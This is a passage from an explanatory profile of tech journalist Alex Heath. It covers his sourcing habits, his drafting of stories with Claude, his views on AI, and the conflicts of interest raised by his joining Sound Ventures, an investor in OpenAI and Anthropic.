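In the same interviews, Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system that it would call AGI by the end of 2026. That forecast can be judged against OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, although OpenAI still decides whether a system qualifies.

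Heath also used his access to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for an episode of the new podcast. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* covers many of the same subjects, and Heath introduced it with the same quote about momentum.

### How he says he works

Heath distrusts new sources and prefers documents. He told Walk that a source's motive is usually easy to work out at the start, and that getting something wrong probably bothers him more than anything else.

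He advises new reporters to become one of the world's three best reporters on a narrow subject that matters. He spent about ten years trying to do this with social media, and for a while, he said, he knew Facebook's organization chart better than many of the employees he talked to. A reporter who knows who works for whom can tell who would have seen a memo and whether a source could know what they claim. If he were starting now, he would cover only OpenAI and Anthropic.

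He now writes with the help of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In a February 2026 interview with TBPN, a live technology show that OpenAI bought that spring, he described Claude as his first-pass editor and said it had halved the time he spent on a story. TBPN Digest's *Sources' Alex Heath on breaking scoops, using AI as his editor* (2026) adds that he used the saved time to improve his stories instead of publishing more.

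Heath uses Claude to write his first drafts as well as to edit. Maxwell Zeff described the process in WIRED's *Meet the Tech Reporters Using AI* that March, and Rafael (2026) summarized it in detail. Heath connected Claude to his email, calendar, notes and interview transcription service. He also wrote it instructions that include his old articles, notes on how he structures a newsletter, and ten commandments for writing like Alex Heath. Claude produces a draft, and he spends up to 30 minutes asking for changes. He writes some passages himself.

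Heath told WIRED that he spends 30 to 40 percent less time writing this way, a lower estimate than he had given a month earlier. He had always hated starting a piece from nothing, but he said that now "it's actually kind of fun."

Not everyone liked this. WIRED forbids its staff to use AI for writing or editing, and Zeff cited research by Google DeepMind suggesting that people who rely lazily on AI write more alike, with less voice and a more neutral stance. *AI Drafting My Stories?* (2026), subtitled "Over My Dead Body," is by a WIRED columnist who took Heath's habits as a starting point.

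Heath answers that people pay him for scoops, not for his prose. That is persuasive for a short news story, since a leaked memo is just as valuable whoever writes the sentences around it. It is weaker for analysis, where most of the work is deciding what matters and a draft already reflects some of those decisions.

Several older journalists told Zeff that the arrangement reminded them of the rewrite desk, where newspaper staff wrote stories from facts that reporters phoned in. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a rewrite editor was a second journalist who could doubt a claim and ask where it came from. A solo publisher who uses Claude this way has to catch its mistakes himself.

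Confidentiality is also a concern because Heath has given a product made by Anthropic, a company he covers, access to his email and notes. These may identify people who could lose their jobs for talking to him. It isn't known what he keeps out of those accounts, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has misused them, but a source inside the company might reasonably ask him about this access.

### What he thinks about AI

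Heath told Walk in January 2026 that AI was the biggest story in technology ever, "and maybe the world?" He said he deeply regretted not paying more attention to the field before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Much of his attention in those years had gone to virtual and augmented reality. He admitted he had expected augmented reality glasses to matter more by now, based on the leading companies' spending and hopes. He thinks AI is making the glasses more appealing.

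His fullest statement on AI is in the launch post. He called it "brittle and buggy" but noted that millions of people were forming relationships with chatbots and that language models were quickly changing how people make software. He expected control of talent, distribution and computing power to define the next era. He wrote that the world would probably look very different in a few years, and that even the people building the technology had trouble predicting how.

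A year later, in September 2026, he argued that if AI makes products easy to build, more companies will compete for the same limited attention. A good product will be only the start, and founders will also need to know what they stand for and how to reach people. The argument is plausible, though he made it while explaining why he was joining investors who specialize in helping founders find an audience.

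These views are mostly about competition and products. He came closest to the public argument over AI on ACCESS in April 2026, after two attacks on Altman's home. He and Hamburger discussed why the attacks pointed to what Vox Media summarized as "a real reputational crisis for the AI industry," which concerns how people see the industry rather than whether their fears are justified.

Heath does not appear to have taken a public position on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it. He has asked Altman and others about safety many times, but the opinions in those interviews are theirs.

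## Why did he become an investor, and what does that change for readers?

On September 10, 2026, Heath announced that he was joining Sound Ventures, a Los Angeles venture capital firm, as a partner on its investing team. He had never invested in a startup before. In his post on Sources, he wrote that he had got to know many of the most influential founders in technology over ten years of reporting, and added, "Now I want to back them."

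Heath had met Guy Oseary through a mutual friend about a year earlier, around the time Heath launched Sources. Oseary co-founded the firm and manages musicians. Over the following months Heath got to know Effie Epstein, who runs Sound with Oseary, and the rest of the team. He and Oseary first discussed a smaller role as an adviser. As Oseary described what he wanted to build, Heath began asking himself, "What if I went all in?"

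Part of the appeal was Oseary's background in music, where his job was to find unusually talented performers and help them reach an audience. Heath thinks founders increasingly need the same help. He also cited the firm's record and said he had long been interested in venture capital. He wrote that much of what he enjoyed about journalism carries over to investing, such as spotting a trend early and working out which founders deserve attention. The search is similar, but unlike a reporter, who publishes what he finds, an investor often has good reason to keep quiet until he has bought the shares.

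Heath was blunter with Newcomer the day before the announcement. "I am hanging up my capital J journalist hat," he said. He said he would stop pursuing adversarial scoops, broadly those a company would rather not see published, but would keep doing big interviews and writing about interesting startups, including some he invests in. He still owns Sources and says he will run it independently of his work at Sound. He also plans to put more money into the podcast, with guests from companies in which Sound holds shares and from elsewhere.

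### The firm he joined

Oseary and the actor Ashton Kutcher launched Sound in 2015. By the summer of 2026, Kutcher was leaving, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ashton Kutcher is leaving Sound Ventures to start a new VC firm*. Sound had shifted to investing in larger, more established companies, and he wanted to back younger ones. His partner in the new firm, Morgan Beller, had helped lead Libra, the Facebook currency project that Heath uncovered in 2018.

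After Kutcher left, Oseary, Epstein and Heath were the only people at Sound with the title of partner, according to Newcomer. That is a senior position for a first-time investor. Sound got someone many founders already knew while it was trying to raise $300 million for its fifth main fund. It expected the first investors to commit that month.

The money in a venture capital fund comes from investors such as pension funds, universities and wealthy families. The firm buys shares in companies and tries to sell them for much more several years later, usually after a company lists on the stock market or is bought. It typically charges its investors about 2 percent of the fund each year, which covers salaries and other costs, and keeps about 20 percent of any profit. If a $300 million fund eventually returned $900 million, the firm would collect about $6 million a year in fees and keep about $120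 million of the $600 million profit. Sound's terms may differ.

### Sound's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Sound made its big move into AI in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT, when it raised a separate $240 million fund for AI companies. Investors offered more money than it had sought, as Pringle (2023) reported in *Ashton Kutcher has launched an oversubscribed A.I. investment fund worth $240 million*. Sound said at the time that it managed over $1 billion in total and listed Airbnb and Uber among its earlier investments.

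The AI fund was unusually concentrated. Sound initially planned to back only six companies with it, according to Los Angeles Business Journal's *Sound Ventures Launches an AI Fund*, and the first three were OpenAI, Anthropic and Stability AI, which makes image generators. The Anthropic investment was part of a $450 million round that also included Google, Salesforce and Zoom. socalTECH's *Sound Ventures Backs Anthropic In $450M Round* (2023) noted that Sound had not disclosed how much it invested.

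Newcomer has since reported the amounts. Sound invested $55 million in OpenAI at a $27 billion valuation and $35 million in Anthropic at a $5 billion valuation. It then used its position as an early shareholder to raise much more through special purpose vehicles, funds that collect money to buy shares in a single company. These vehicles invested another $370 million in OpenAI and about $400 million in Anthropic.

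Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, ten weeks after Heath's announcement. It sold shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Sound owned about 0.5 percent. Young (2026), in *Kutcher-backed fund's Anthropic stake valued at $7bn as IPO prices at $83*, cites Bloomberg's estimate that this stake would be worth about $7 billion at the slightly lower valuation Anthropic had been aiming for. That is roughly sixteen times the $435 million Sound had invested, and more than the $6.5 billion at which the firm had valued all its holdings in September.

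Most of the gain belongs to the outsiders whose money Sound invested, and the firm's share goes to several people. Heath may get none of it, because partners often receive a share of the profit only from funds raised after they join. Neither his post nor the Newcomer interview mentions how Sound pays him. But he would still benefit indirectly, because a return like this will make it easier for the firm to raise its next fund.

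### The conflict of interest

Sound gains when OpenAI and Anthropic become more valuable, and Heath interviews the people who run such companies. A good interview can help a company hire, find customers and raise money. A podcast episode is unlikely to add much to a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but even a 1 percent rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $70 million to the value of Sound's stake. That is many times what Heath's business, Sources, took in during its first year.

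Relationships probably matter more than the share price. Founders of sought-after companies can choose their investors, so investors work to stay on good terms with them. Before Sound invested in Anthropic, Kutcher got permission from Sam Altman, because OpenAI and Anthropic compete directly. Young attributes that detail to Bloomberg. Asking was sensible for an investor in OpenAI, but a reporter who asked Altman's permission before writing about Anthropic would lose all credibility. Heath's job now gives him a reason to stay on good terms with Altman, who is also one of his most valuable guests.

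Owning shares in both companies gives Heath less reason to favor one over the other, but it also gives him a financial reason to favor both over Google and Meta, which he has also covered for years. He also has a stake in people believing that AI companies are worth what investors are paying for them. Altman himself told reporters in 2025 that investors were overexcited about AI. Heath is in an awkward position to press that point in an interview, because his firm has put more than $800 million into two AI companies.

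The conflict is sharper with startups, because one favorable article can greatly help a little-known company. If Heath writes about a startup he likes, the founder may be grateful and let Sound buy shares. If Sound has already invested, the article may raise the value of its stake. A clear disclosure in the article would address much of this problem, since readers could discount his enthusiasm.

A note can't help readers when Heath doesn't write an article at all. He might not cover a startup with a better product than one in Sound's portfolio, or he might learn that a portfolio company is in trouble and not report it. He might even be obliged to keep quiet, because founders show investors their sales figures and plans on the understanding that these will stay private. He may therefore know more about startups than he did as a reporter but be free to publish less.

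His sources have to think about this too. An OpenAI employee who sends Heath a troubling memo is now sending it to a partner in a firm that owns part of OpenAI. The founder of a company that competes with one of Sound's may also be more careful with him. Other people will want to talk to him more. One of the two readers who commented under his announcement congratulated him and added, "Excited to share some deals with you!"

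### What subscribers lose

Many of Heath's best stories were adversarial in the sense he now means, including those on the Oculus stands at Best Buy, Meta's staff meeting about signing bonuses and Altman's message about computing power. In each, Heath reported something the company had not chosen to make public.

Giving up such stories also weakens his defense of drafting articles with Claude, because that defense rested on the value of his scoops. He may still learn about a product or a funding round early, but companies often share such news willingly, and readers can usually get it from the announcement a day later.

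The interviews are a better reason to keep reading. Heath told Newcomer he thinks he is pretty good at "getting founders to open up," and the new job may help. Founders may speak more freely to someone who isn't looking for a damaging story, and an investor who has studied a market may ask better questions about it. But founders may also speak freely because they expect him to let a weak answer pass.

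### The case for the arrangement

Heath has been open about the change. He announced the job himself and said in the same post that Sound backed OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. He also no longer claims to be a journalist in the traditional sense, so he avoids the most serious objection, that an investor is presenting himself as an independent reporter.

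His promise to run Sources independently is harder to assess. It means that he, not Sound, owns the publication, and presumably that his colleagues at the firm won't choose his guests or approve his articles. But it can't separate his own two roles, because he both decides whom to interview for Sources and helps decide which companies Sound should back.

When Newcomer asked Oseary how he felt about Heath keeping Sources, he replied, "I still manage Madonna. I still manage the Red Hot Chili Peppers." This fairly answers the worry that a second business will distract a partner. It doesn't address the conflict of interest, because readers of Sources, unlike Madonna's fans, rely on an investor for information about the companies he invests in.

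Other technology writers became investors before Heath. Michael Arrington, who founded the startup news site TechCrunch, set up a venture fund in 2011 with backing from AOL, the site's owner. He left within weeks after an argument over whether he could invest in companies that TechCrunch covered. M.G. Siegler, who later analyzed the reports of Meta's $100 million signing bonuses, went from TechCrunch to the same fund and then to Google's venture arm, and he kept writing. Readers can get something useful from an investor who writes. But Heath owns Sources and is its only reporter, whereas TechCrunch had other journalists who could object to Arrington's investments.

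Newcomer treated the move mostly as good news for Heath, noting that he was leaving at a high point, but also called him a "not-so-independent tech media persona." Heath did not really dispute this, saying, "This world is pretty blurry."

### Disclosure and timing

The announcement on Sources gives no amounts for Sound's holdings and leaves out the roughly $770 million that the firm later put into OpenAI and Anthropic. Heath also did not commit there to repeating the disclosure whenever he interviews someone from a company that Sound partly owns, or to staying out of the firm's decisions about companies he covers. A listener who comes across an interview with Altman the following spring may not have seen the September post, and would need to hear about the stake in the episode itself.

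Readers can check some of what Heath reports about Anthropic for themselves. The company filed its finances with the American securities regulator in October and, now that its shares trade publicly, has to keep reporting them, so anyone can compare what an Anthropic executive tells him about revenue with the published accounts. Private startups, where his conflict of interest is sharper, generally don't publish their accounts.

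Heath's cover story on OpenAI appeared in Time on August 26, 2026, fifteen days before he announced the job. His podcast interview with Altman also came out shortly before the announcement. He had known Oseary for much of the previous year, but neither his post nor the Newcomer interview gives a date for the first conversation about an advisory role or the start of job talks. Readers therefore can't tell from the dates alone whether those talks overlapped with his work on the Time story.
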